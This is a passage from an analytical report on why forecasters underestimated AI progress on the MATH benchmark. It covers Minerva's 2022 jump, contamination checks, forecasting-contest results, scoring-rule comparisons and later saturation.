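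Some of the gain from training on mathematical text seems to have come from better calculation, because the gain shrank when Azerbayev and colleagues let the models run Python. Without Python, Code Llama 7B scored 4.5% and Llemma 7B, the same model trained further on mathematical text, scored 18.0%. With Python, which gave them a calculator and an algebra package, they scored 17.2% and 21.5%. The extra training therefore added 13.5 points without Python and 4.3 with it. At 34B, the gain fell from 12.8 points to 3.6. However, the tests with and without Python used different prompts, and without Python the base models may also have lost marks for poorly formed answers. On two multiple-choice tests, Code Llama 7B scored below chance, largely because it failed to finish its reasoning with a valid answer.

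The mathematical text also helped with primary-school problems, but less. On GSM8K, it raised the 62B model's single-answer score from 33.0% to 52.4%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, compared with 8.3 on MATH. The 540B model gained only 2.3 points on GSM8K. LLaMA 65B, a general-purpose model with no special mathematical training, roughly matched Minerva 62B on GSM8K. It scored 50.9% with one answer and 69.7% with voting, compared with Minerva's 52.4% and 68.5%. On MATH, however, LLaMA scored 10.6% and Minerva 27.6%.

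### Papers, web pages and copied problems

Minerva's training mixture gave equal weight to arXiv papers and mathematical web pages. Google published no model trained on only one of them, so the 24.8-point gain can only be attributed to the two together. The papers may have contributed less than half of it, because research articles rarely contain worked solutions to school problems, while web pages include homework forums and lecture notes.

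Azerbayev and colleagues compared six mixtures of papers, web pages and code in short training runs, measuring each model's perplexity on the MATH training problems. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each point, so 1 would mean perfect prediction. The two mixtures with twice as much web text as papers did best, at 1.478 and 1.482. The four with at least as much weight on papers as on web pages scored between 1.485 and 1.489. The ordering favors web text, but the differences are under 1%, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts a written solution, not whether it can solve the problem itself. All six mixtures also contained a substantial share of papers, so the test cannot show how a model would do without them. LLaMA's result also hints that papers were not the main ingredient, since its general training data included arXiv papers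 and it still scored only 10.6% on MATH at 65 billion parameters.

The web pages may have helped because they contained test problems. Azerbayev and colleagues searched their public collection for any 30 consecutive tokens from a MATH test problem or its official solution. They found matches for about 7% of the problem statements and 0.6% of the solutions. They read 100 of the matches between a problem and a web page, and half of the pages gave the right final answer, nearly always by a different method from the official solution. Google had searched Minerva's web pages for 100 problems the model solved and found no copies. The results may differ partly because the teams searched for different problems. Three-quarters of the problems with a match in the public collection were at difficulty levels 4 and 5, whereas Google searched for those on which Minerva's votes agreed most, which were probably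 easier.

The copies seem to have helped Llemma little. The 34B model solved 6.1% of the level 5 problems with a match and 6.4% of those without, and the other levels show no consistent pattern. Across all levels, it solved 60 of the 370 test problems with a match. Even if it had recalled all 60 answers, they would account for 1.2 of the 25 percentage points it scored, less than a tenth of what the mathematical training added. The search could not catch reworded copies, so recall could account for somewhat more, but leaked problems would have to be many times more common than the matches found to explain most of the gain.

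## Why the forecasters missed it

In July 2022 Steinhardt compared the contest's first forecasts with the results. The MATH and MMLU results were both above the crowd's 90% credible intervals. The other two were inside the intervals, though some way from the medians. In the table, a positive error means the result was higher than the forecast.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds | 90% interval |
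|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | outside |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | outside |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | inside |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | inside |

The forecasters guessed far too low on both tests of language models, but only slightly too low on video recognition and too high on adversarial robustness, so they were not simply underrating AI research. The slow progress on robustness worried Steinhardt, who regards it as a safety property. Experts had made a similar mistake before. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, language then advanced faster than they predicted, and games and robotics more slowly.

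If the crowd's intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. But the results were not independent, because the same advances in language models can raise both MATH and MMLU scores, so the number of misses is weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 5% figure suggests. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence. Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

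### Pay, the entry form and the number on the screen

Steinhardt wondered whether the contest had paid too little for careful work. But Samotsvety, which he paid far better, did not expect the jump either. Its forecast for 2026 gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%. Because the record cannot fall, a consistent forecast for June 2022 could not have given a higher chance, and the group presumably thought the chance far smaller. Higher pay might still have improved the Hypermind forecasts, but nobody tested this by offering the same people more money for the same question.

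Hypermind's cap on the spread of forecasts cannot explain Samotsvety's forecast, because Samotsvety used a tool that did not restrict the shape of the distribution. The cap did not limit Lifland's MATH forecast either, since he chose a spread below the maximum. It may have affected his MMLU forecast. He had asked in his notes why the maximum was so low, and he later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the cap had been looser.

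Forecasters can give extreme outcomes too little probability even when the form allows more. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland reviewed his record on Metaculus and found that too many results had landed among the 5% of outcomes he thought least likely. He suggested adding a wide, low-weight component to allow for things he had not thought of.

Widening a bell curve would have worked poorly. For a 90% interval centred on 12.7% to include 50.3%, a normal distribution needs a standard deviation of about 23 points. It then puts 40% of its probability below 6.9%, even though the record could not fall below that score. A forecast with two peaks would have avoided this, but Hypermind's form did not accept one.

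In a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, one participant guessed that displaying the current value had pulled ignorant forecasters downward. Perhaps it did, but the crowd still predicted that the MATH record would nearly double within eleven months and pass 50% by 2025. Steinhardt, who knew the current value without the display, expected less progress. He wrote in August 2021 that he was not sure the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. If forecasters were generally pulled toward current values, the robustness forecast should also have been too low, but it was too high.

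### How good the forecasters were

Steinhardt's opinion of the Hypermind forecasters fell over time. In July 2022 he argued that they showed no obvious lack of skill, because their forecasts were closer than his own and probably closer than a typical machine-learning researcher's would have been. He later remarked that, in retrospect, the forecasters seemed not to be especially good at AI questions or not to have tried hard enough. The comparison with researchers was weak from the start. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* he acknowledged that the expert opinions he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations, whereas the forecasters had committed to numbers.

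But people with better credentials missed the jump too. Steinhardt had consulted forecasters who specialized in AI as a check, and progress surprised them. Lifland, who ranked first on the forecasting platform INFER, had predicted slower progress than the crowd. He missed badly on both MATH and MMLU but still finished 70th of 146 in Hypermind's 2022 ranking, slightly above average, which would be hard to explain if most of his competitors had seen the jump coming. (The ranking lists about twice as many people as Steinhardt's count of 60 to 70, possibly because participation was counted differently.) Lifland also belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may share some reasoning and should not count as fully independent checks.

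Another group of superforecasters made much the same mistake a year later, with more evidence available. By then, the papers on worked solutions and voting had been public for months. In the first stage of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, around July 2022, the group's 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to predict Minerva, though he allowed that some may have run out of time.

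Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. This may help explain the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, but it is a less convincing explanation of the forecast for June 2022, only nine months after the contest stopped taking entries. A more expert crowd might have done somewhat better, but the specialists' failure suggests that the evidence itself was misleading.

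### One published score and many untested models

Everyone who made a forecast in 2021 started from the 6.9% score on MATH that one research group had reported. A published record can be lower than what existing models could score, because nobody has tested a better model or because somebody tested it with a poor prompt.

The 19.1% that Lewkowycz and colleagues measured for OpenAI's davinci-002 gives a rough idea of how large this gap was in June 2022. If someone had published that result in time, the record would have risen by 12.2 points without any new model or method. That is 28% of the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% if measured in points, or 44% in log-odds. Against that record, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too low by 6.4 points instead of 37.6.

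Voting would have raised davinci-002's score to between 32% and 37% if it had multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 to 2.5, as it did for other models. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not report such a run, and voting may have affected OpenAI's model differently. Still, a group without Google's training text could probably have passed 30% before the deadline by paying for enough samples. The training text and the larger model account for the rest of the gap to 50.3%.

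Other results also suggested untested ability. Drori and colleagues found that the latest GPT-3 solved 18.8% of questions from university mathematics courses when given only the question, and 30.8% with solved examples and chain-of-thought prompting. These questions were not from MATH, so the result could not change the record on that benchmark.

Forecasters could not have seen any of this when the contest closed in September 2021, because OpenAI had not yet released davinci-002. But they could have noticed that the existing tests showed little about what current models could do. For example, nobody had let the largest GPT-3 write out its working on MATH. The best recorded score could not go down, so uncertainty about existing models should have lengthened only the upper tail of the forecast.

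### Improvements that arrived together

A forecaster who foresaw all of the methods would also have had to guess how soon somebody would combine them. A single team could use them all because each changes a different part of the process. Training on mathematical text changes the model's parameters, worked solutions change the prompt, and voting changes how the final answer is chosen.

The effects of such improvements multiply. Suppose each one doubles the odds of a correct answer. Starting from 6.9%, one doubling gives 12.9%, two give 22.9%, three give 37.2% and four give 54.3%. The crowd's forecast for June 2022 amounts to about one doubling and Minerva's score to nearly four, most of them from the further training on mathematical text. Someone who considered each method separately, and allowed for perhaps one success within the year, could easily have forecast about 13%.

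Separate groups did not test their methods on MATH as they developed them, so the record stayed flat. If they had, it would have climbed in steps and given some warning. A flat record can look like evidence that all attempts to solve a problem are failing.

Lifland wrote in his retrospective that part of his error was underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew their interest to language models.

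This explanation fits MATH better than MMLU. The 67.5% on MMLU came from Chinchilla, a general-purpose model that DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had announced in March 2022. Chinchilla used no special training text or vote to get that score. Forecasters must also have underestimated how fast ordinary language models were improving, which would have made their MATH forecast somewhat too low even if nobody had built Minerva.

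### If the question had closed a day earlier

Google announced Minerva on 30 June, the last day that counted for the forecast. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high. Steinhardt would have reported that forecasters were too optimistic about competition mathematics. The MMLU forecast would still have been wrong, because Chinchilla's result was already three months old.

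If Minerva had been announced on 1 July 2022, its result would have counted toward the June 2023 question instead. The median forecast for that question was 21%, which would also have been too low.

Forecasting a record on a fixed date requires predicting both how large the next improvement will be and whether someone will publish it in time. The crowd's smooth medians don't separate the two. In hindsight, the 12.7% forecast was a poor guide to the size of the improvement, and its timing was partly luck. A forecaster who gave equal chances to a record still at 6.9% and a record near 50% would have described the situation in late June much better, even though nobody was about to publish a score midway between them.

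One outcome also cannot show whether a forecaster is generally overconfident. Someone who gives each of fifty breakthroughs a 2% chance should expect one of them to happen. But an outcome does count heavily against a forecast that gave it almost no probability. By Planned Obsolescence's account, the crowd's distribution did not allow for scores above 50% even as a rare event, as a 5% probability would have done.

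One reader of Lifland's retrospective argued that because the forecasts had all predicted progress that was too slow, people should expect human-level AI sooner as well. Lifland replied that a few results should not change anyone's view very much. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average question in that analysis, but not enough to strongly outweigh it. He did move his own median date for transformative AI earlier, to around 2050, partly because of MATH. He called his method for making such adjustments brittle because it depended on how surprising a result felt. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics, also discussed what people should and should not conclude from the miss.

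### How quickly earlier benchmarks had moved

Forecasters often start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. For MATH, the obvious comparison is progress on other tests in the first year or two after their release. In a comment on the July 2022 results, the AI researcher Owain Evans pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The record score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. This gain of 2.50 in log-odds is almost the same as MATH's 2.61, and it happened years before the contest.

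Evans thought the forecasters should have given more than a 5% chance even to a score of 80%, though he admitted he was judging in hindsight. He also saw reason to expect uneven progress in mathematics, because once a model can reliably do simple arithmetic or algebra, many problems that depend on it come within reach at about the same time.

A broader comparison had appeared in April 2021, four months before the contest opened. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform for building tests with current models in the loop, and its first figure plots how quickly scores on popular benchmarks had approached human performance. The plot puts the first score on each benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0. For a score s, a first score s₀ and human performance h, the position is

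(s − h)/(h − s₀).

Steinhardt used 90% as an approximate expert score on MATH. With that score as the human level, the crowd's forecast is at −0.93 and Minerva is at −0.48, so the crowd expected the record to close 7% of the gap to that level and Minerva closed 52%. If the human level is instead the score of the student who got 40%, Minerva is at +0.31, well past it. How fast progress looks in such a plot depends heavily on whom the researchers tested.

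Popular benchmarks are also a biased sample, since researchers probably lose interest in tests on which nobody makes progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) gives examples of three histories. Scores on the image test ImageNet rose steadily, those on the video test UCF101 levelled off, and those on PROTEINS stagnated before a sudden burst. MATH turned out to resemble PROTEINS. The study also notes that many recent language benchmarks had quickly approached saturation, where little room for improvement remains. It appeared in March 2022, too late for the contest, but many of the histories it describes were already public.

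Lifland concluded that he had given too little weight to fast progress on new language benchmarks. His example was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which models passed human performance in about a year and a half. He added that he had not seen a thorough analysis of the base rate for such progress. SuperGLUE is a weaker precedent than LAMBADA because the first models tested on it started much closer to human performance than GPT-2 did on MATH.

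Later work supports the general pattern but doesn't settle how fast scores on a new benchmark should rise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that saturation was widespread and increased with age. After controlling for age, it found no significant association between a benchmark's citation count and saturation. MATH was only fifteen months old when Minerva appeared, and the record of 50.3% was still far from saturation. An average based on older, nearly solved tests therefore does little to predict a first large jump.

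### A statistical model of record jumps

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) provides a more systematic base rate. Erdil and Sevilla began with speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its public records are unusually complete. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. The paper came out after Minerva, but its data end in November 2021, so the forecasters could have consulted nearly all of the same records.

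The model predicts the size of an improvement from its place in the sequence. If Δ is the gain in log-odds from the t-th improvement on a benchmark,

ln Δ = α + β ln t + ε,

where ε is random variation. The average α is −1.545 and β is −0.573. Because β is negative, later improvements tend to be smaller. For the first improvement, ln t is zero, so the typical gain is e⁻¹·⁵⁴⁵, or about 0.21. That would have taken the MATH record from 6.9% to only 8.4%.

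Minerva's gain of 2.61 was about twelve times as large as the typical first improvement. The logarithm of 2.61 is 0.96, which is 2.51 above the average α. The standard deviation is about 1.17 after combining the variation between benchmarks with the variation between improvements, so the jump was a little over two standard deviations above the average. Under the model, a jump at least this large has a probability of about 1.6%, or 1.0% if the calculation leaves out differences between benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla similarly estimate that, in general, about one in fifty improvements should be ten times as large as recent ones.

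For the first improvement on MATH, the model's 95th percentile is 24% and its 99th is 65%. Its median is lower than the crowd's, and its upper tail is much longer. Minerva's score would have fallen outside the model's 90% interval too, but such a score would not have been practically impossible under the model.

These figures are for a single improvement. Three improvements within the period would have raised the chance of reaching 50.3% to perhaps 4%. Erdil and Sevilla wrote less about the timing of improvements than about their size, and they fitted the model only to benchmarks with at least four published records, which excludes tests that researchers abandoned early. The estimate is rough, but it required no knowledge of Minerva. Past records could have justified a longer upper tail in 2021, but not a median anywhere near 50%.

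### What a small allowance would have cost

Comparing two forecasts shows how much a forecaster gives up by allowing for a breakthrough. The first is a normal distribution with a mean of 12.7% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, since the comparison doesn't need Hypermind's full distribution. The second forecast gives the same curve a weight of 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over scores from 0 to 100%.

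The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of a forecast's probability density at the actual result, measured in nats. Higher scores are better. At 12.7, the first forecast has a density of 0.0798, and the second has 0.9 × 0.0798 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0728. At 50.3, the normal curve's density is practically zero, while the even spread still contributes 0.001.

| Result | Normal forecast | With the 10% spread | Difference |
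|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7% | −2.53 | −2.62 | −0.09 |
| 50.3% | −30.80 | −6.91 | +23.90 |

The allowance for a jump lowers a forecast's log score by about 0.09 nats if the median is exactly right and raises it by about 24 nats if the result is Minerva's 50.3%. If these were the only two possible results, the allowance would improve the expected score whenever the probability of Minerva's result exceeded 0.4%. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, the probability of a jump at least that large is 1% to 2%.

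The logarithmic rule penalizes forecasts unusually heavily for leaving out a possibility. Another proper scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score, penalizes a forecast according to how far its probability lies from the result. Under that rule, the 10% spread worsens the score by 0.34 points if the result is 12.7 and improves it by 4.4 if the result is 50.3, so it improves the expected score only if the chance of the higher result exceeds about 7%. Some of the hedge's apparent value therefore comes from the choice of the logarithmic rule.

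A forecaster who relied on past jumps in the record might have given the even spread a weight of 2% instead of 10%. Compared with leaving the even spread out, a 2% weight worsens the logarithmic score by only 0.02 nats if the result is 12.7%, and still improves it by 22 nats if the result is 50.3%.

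## Later forecasts of MATH and how they resolved

After the first forecast missed, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to make numerical forecasts. On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Google announced Minerva, he gave his own median forecast of 73% for the MATH record in June 2023. He explained his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

The forecast took his research group an hour. The members listed what might matter, looked up facts, wrote down first guesses, then discussed and revised them.

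### How Steinhardt arrived at 73%

The record had risen from 6.9% in early March 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. Steinhardt put this at about 2.9 percentage points a month, and another year at that pace gives

50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%.

His rate implies an interval of 15 months, but it was closer to 16, so the actual pace was about 2.7 points a month, which gives a score of 83%. He did not expect linear progress, because on earlier benchmarks a huge first gain had usually been followed by slower improvement. He therefore cut the pace to 60% of the trend, which gives a score of 71%. He chose 60% by judging how many easy improvements still seemed to be available. The trend was also weak evidence, since it was based on only two scores and the record had not changed for most of the time between them.

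The group also listed possible improvements and guessed how much each would raise the score. Better ways of choosing among sampled answers looked most promising. Minerva 62B produced at least one properly reasoned solution in 256 attempts for at least 68% of the problems, but voting selected the right answer for only 43%. Choosing better could therefore add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8.

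He derived another estimate from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which had shown that PaLM had trained on too little text for its size. Fixing this seemed to be worth about as much as making the model four times larger. Minerva had gained about 7 points when its size rose by a factor of 8.7, so a factor of four should add

7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7 ≈ 4.5 points,

which he put at about 4. But somebody would have to pay for training such a model.

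Steinhardt's median forecast was a gain of 21 points, to about 71%, if Google or another large organization tried to raise the score. He gave a 25% chance to a gain below 14 points (a score of about 64%) and a 20% chance to one above 28 points (about 78%). As a check, the group estimated that Minerva lost around 15 points to calculation errors, which looked fairly easy to fix. But the problems Minerva still got wrong were harder than those it solved, and its training data already included most of the mathematics on arXiv.

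These estimates assumed that somebody would try to improve on the existing MATH results. Steinhardt counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at a constant rate, the chance of a year without one is e⁻¹·⁷, or 18%. He guessed that large projects aimed at mathematics appear at a rate of 1.1 a year, which makes the chance of a year without one 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. But he thought a year without one would probably lack the other too, and that a lab might build a better model without testing it on MATH, so he put the chance of almost no progress at 12%.

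Putting this together, he arrived at a median of 71%. The Metaculus crowd was at 74%, and he moved to 73%. His final forecast gave a 10% chance to a score below 55%, which would mean little progress that year, and 10% to a score above 90%, which would mean another large jump.

### The result for June 2023

The record on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 and took a majority vote over 1,860 solutions to each problem. The table compares this result with forecasts made before and after Minerva. A positive error means the result was higher than the forecast.

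| Forecast for June 2023 | Median | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | +48.6 | +2.15 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | −3.4 | −0.17 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | −4.4 | −0.22 |
| Metaculus, last forecast | 76.3% | −6.7 | −0.34 |

Forecasters in July 2022 knew about Minerva, which accounts for most of their improvement over the 2021 forecasts. The 2021 crowd's medians implied a rise of about 0.69 in log-odds a year. Adding a year of that rise to Minerva's 50.3% gives 67% for June 2023, which is closer to the result than any of the forecasts in the table.

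How the 2022 forecasts rank by accuracy means little. Lightman and colleagues tested their model on 500 problems, so its score has a standard error of about two percentage points. On another 500 problems, Hypermind's median might easily have been closer to the score than Steinhardt's.

Metaculus opened its question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) on 4 July 2022. The crowd's forecast got worse over time. Its last lower and upper quartiles were 70.7% and 79.5%, and the result fell just below that range. This is a small miss, since a quarter of results should fall below the lower quartile, but the crowd had more information than in July 2022. *Let's Verify Step by Step* appeared a month before the deadline with two scores, 69.6% and 78.2%, and uncertainty about which would count may explain the error.

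### Why the higher score did not count

Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% by replacing the vote with a verifier, a second model that rates solutions. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps in model-written solutions, and the verifier learned to predict those labels. It could therefore give a lower rating to a solution that reached the correct answer despite a false step. The earlier verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained for GSM8K learned only from whether the final answer was correct.

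To train on more problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training set and tested on the other 500. The forecasting rules allowed any training except on the test problems, so Steinhardt excluded the verifier's score.

Lightman and colleagues measured the 78.2% on problems they had held back, which is sound practice, so the exclusion does not mean the score was inflated. But their verifier was trained on thousands of problems that earlier record holders could not use, so excluding the result kept the scores comparable.

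Steinhardt's ruling that the 69.6% score counted, and not the 78.2%, also affected how accurate the forecasts look. The two scores differ by 8.6 points, which is more than any 2022 forecast missed by. If 78.2% had counted, the Steinhardt and Metaculus forecasts would have been too low instead of too high, and the result would have fallen at about the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. Hypermind's forecast would have been 14 points too low. Steinhardt had acknowledged that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to enter a forecast on a question he would also judge. His ruling reduced his own error by about two points, though the wording of the rule left him little choice.

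### Where the gain came from

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt went back to his list of improvements and guessed how many percentage points each had contributed.

| Possible improvement | His guess in 2022 | His guess in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among sampled answers | 8, at most 25 | 0 (the verifier's gain did not count) |
| Further training on more mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
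| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, at most 10 | 8 |
| A better match between model size and training text | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not on the list | 2 |

The largest item, better reasoning, came about in a way Steinhardt had not expected. In 2022 he was thinking of better prompts, but Lightman and colleagues had the model write solutions to training problems, kept those with the correct final answer, and fine-tuned it on them. They did this only to make the model put each step on a new line, so that a program could separate the steps more easily. Steinhardt suspected that the fine-tuning also taught the model to reason better, because a similar procedure had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%.

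He wrongly expected the next record holder to be trained on more mathematical text than Minerva. GPT-4 received 1.5 billion tokens of further training on mathematics, compared with 26 billion for the largest Minerva. He had not considered that a model might beat the record with less of this training. The size of GPT-4's disadvantage is uncertain, since Lightman and colleagues considered their text better filtered and GPT-4 may have seen plenty of mathematics in its original training.

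These guesses are much less reliable than the earlier decomposition of Minerva's score. Google had published scores with and without the mathematical text and the vote, whereas OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data. Steinhardt's figures add up to 18 points, but the record rose by 19.3. His forecast of the total was good partly because he expected too much from mathematical text and too little from size, and these errors offset each other.

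### How much credit the forecasters deserve

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt first and Hypermind last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats this ranking and concludes that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. That was true of the exam benchmark MMLU, where their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. But on MATH alone, Steinhardt judged Hypermind's forecast better than his own, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

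The ranking therefore depends on one benchmark out of two. The forecasts were also not independent. Steinhardt had adjusted his toward Metaculus, and Hypermind kept its question open until 14 August, four weeks after he published. The second round shows that people who started from the right score could forecast MATH a year ahead to within a few points, but it is weak evidence about who forecasts best.

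### Whether a model could run programs

On 15 August 2023 or soon after, a reader of Steinhardt's review pointed to a new result of 84.3% from GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write Python programs, run them and read the output.

The reader who objected to such tools on MATH replied that a comment from early 2022 had already ruled out calculators. But that comment was on an older Metaculus question about the record before 2025, and nobody had copied the restriction into the newer question. He did not object to such tools on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow calculators.

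Another reader argued that tool use should count, because the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model and a Transformer could in principle contain a part that works as a calculator. The reply was that an exam can ban calculators without banning mental arithmetic.

The objection to tools is convincing if the aim is to compare models with the people who took the test in 2021. But someone who wants to know what mathematical work a company could give an AI system has no reason to forbid them. A forecasting question can serve either purpose, but its writer has to specify which, because whether tools were allowed here made a difference of 14.7 points, between 69.6% and 84.3%. That difference is 0.85 in log-odds, more than a year of progress at the pace the crowd predicted in 2021.

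The result came too late to affect the June 2023 record. But if programs counted, the record had passed 83%, Metaculus's July 2022 median forecast for June 2024, more than ten months early. Whether programs counted could also affect the first round. Drori and colleagues had reported in June 2022 that Codex solved 72.2% of 90 MATH questions by writing programs. Minerva held the record that month only if Steinhardt excluded either programs or results from such a small sample with no geometry questions.

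### The persuasion tournament

A larger group made forecasts for 2024 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They first forecast alone, then tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts. The tournament included short-term questions, such as the one on the MATH record, partly to test whether people who are accurate about the near future hold particular views on long-term risks.

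In the first stage, around the time Minerva appeared, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, but perhaps only because they had already heard of Minerva.

By the final stage, around October, the superforecasters had changed their forecast substantially. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's figures of 50.3% and 12.7% as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Some of their final numbers are known only indirectly, from a check Steinhardt made in August 2023. The 2024 result was still unknown, so he looked at the probability that month's Metaculus crowd gave to the record exceeding each group's 95th percentile. The crowd had seen another year of progress, and its median forecast was 88.9%.

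| Forecast for 2024, made in 2022 | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding it, Metaculus 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, final stage | – | between 88.9% and 95% | 25% |
| AI experts, final stage | 80% | 95% | 15% |
| Steinhardt | 80.7% | 97.5% | 7% |

The range for the superforecasters' 95th percentile comes from the last column. Metaculus gave a 50% chance of a score above 88.9%, a 25% chance of one above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance of one above 95%, so that percentile must lie between 88.9% and 95%. It had risen by at least 34 points since the first stage. A well-placed 95th percentile should have had a 5% chance of being exceeded, which suggests that all three were somewhat low and the superforecasters' was the lowest. Steinhardt's median was nearly the same as the experts', but his range was wider, which he attributed to practice in calibration.

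The 2024 question has since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group gave to the outcomes on three language benchmarks. One of them, QuALITY, tests whether a model understands long texts.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

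The superforecasters gave the MATH result a probability of 9.3%. Events given that probability should happen about once in eleven times, so their error was much milder than the 2021 crowd's. The experts gave the result more than twice that probability, and their logarithmic score was 0.83 nats better. Both groups underestimated progress on all three tests, but these results are less than three separate pieces of evidence because the same new models could raise all three scores.

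The experts' advantage did not extend to the whole tournament. Over the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own field. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about all technology. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

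Progress on MATH was neither rare nor slow, and both predicting no change and extending the trend would have forecast it badly. A no-change forecast made in July 2022 would have kept the record at 50.3%. Extending the trend of 2.9 points a month would have taken the record past 100% before the end of 2023.

### From 69.6% to saturation

The Hypermind crowd's median forecasts from 2021 for June 2024 and June 2025 were far too low. Even forecasters who knew about Minerva's result underestimated the later record on MATH.

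| Date | Hypermind, 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | between 69.6% and 94.8% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The limits for the last two dates rely on the fact that a record cannot fall. The score stood at 69.6% in June 2023 and at 94.8% when Barnett's Metaculus question closed on 1 January 2025. The tournament's figures suggest a narrower range for 2024. If 21.4% was the experts' probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, the record was between their median of 80% and their 95th percentile of 95%. Even the lowest possible value, 69.6%, is more than twice the crowd's forecast of 31%.

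The 2021 median forecast for June 2025 was at least 42.8 percentage points too low. In log-odds, the error was at least 2.8, compared with 1.94 for June 2022 and 2.15 for June 2023. The forecasters underestimated both Minerva's result and the progress that followed. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored about 95%. Steinhardt had interpreted the 2021 forecasts as implying only 80% by about 2028.

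The Metaculus forecast from July 2022 was much better, but it also underestimated progress over the longer period. Its medians of 74%, 83% and 88% for June 2023, 2024 and 2025 imply annual rises of 0.54 and then 0.41 in log-odds, so the crowd expected progress to slow. Progress sped up instead, with the odds of a correct answer multiplying by 2.3 in the year to June 2023 and by about 8 between then and January 2025. The median for June 2023 was slightly too high, but the crowd expected the best system to fail on 12% of the problems in June 2025, and the true figure was at most 5.2%.

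The closing forecast on Barnett's question had a median of 95.05%, with half the probability between 92.9% and 97.1%, and the result was 94.8%. This accuracy is no evidence of foresight, because the question closed on the day it resolved, more than three months after o1's score became public. Forecasters had only to look up the record and allow for a late improvement. The question had opened on 13 December 2021, half a year before Minerva, and only forecasts from its early months could show whether anyone expected the jump.

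The later Metaculus question closed on 29 June 2025 with a similar advantage. For the date still open, Metaculus shows a median of 97.2% and quartiles of 94.7% and 98.8%. After the question closed, Metaculus listed it as awaiting resolution, scheduled for 29 August. By then a new record on MATH could add only a few points, and such small differences are weak evidence of which of two systems is better at mathematics.

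## Whether the same error recurred on harder mathematics tests

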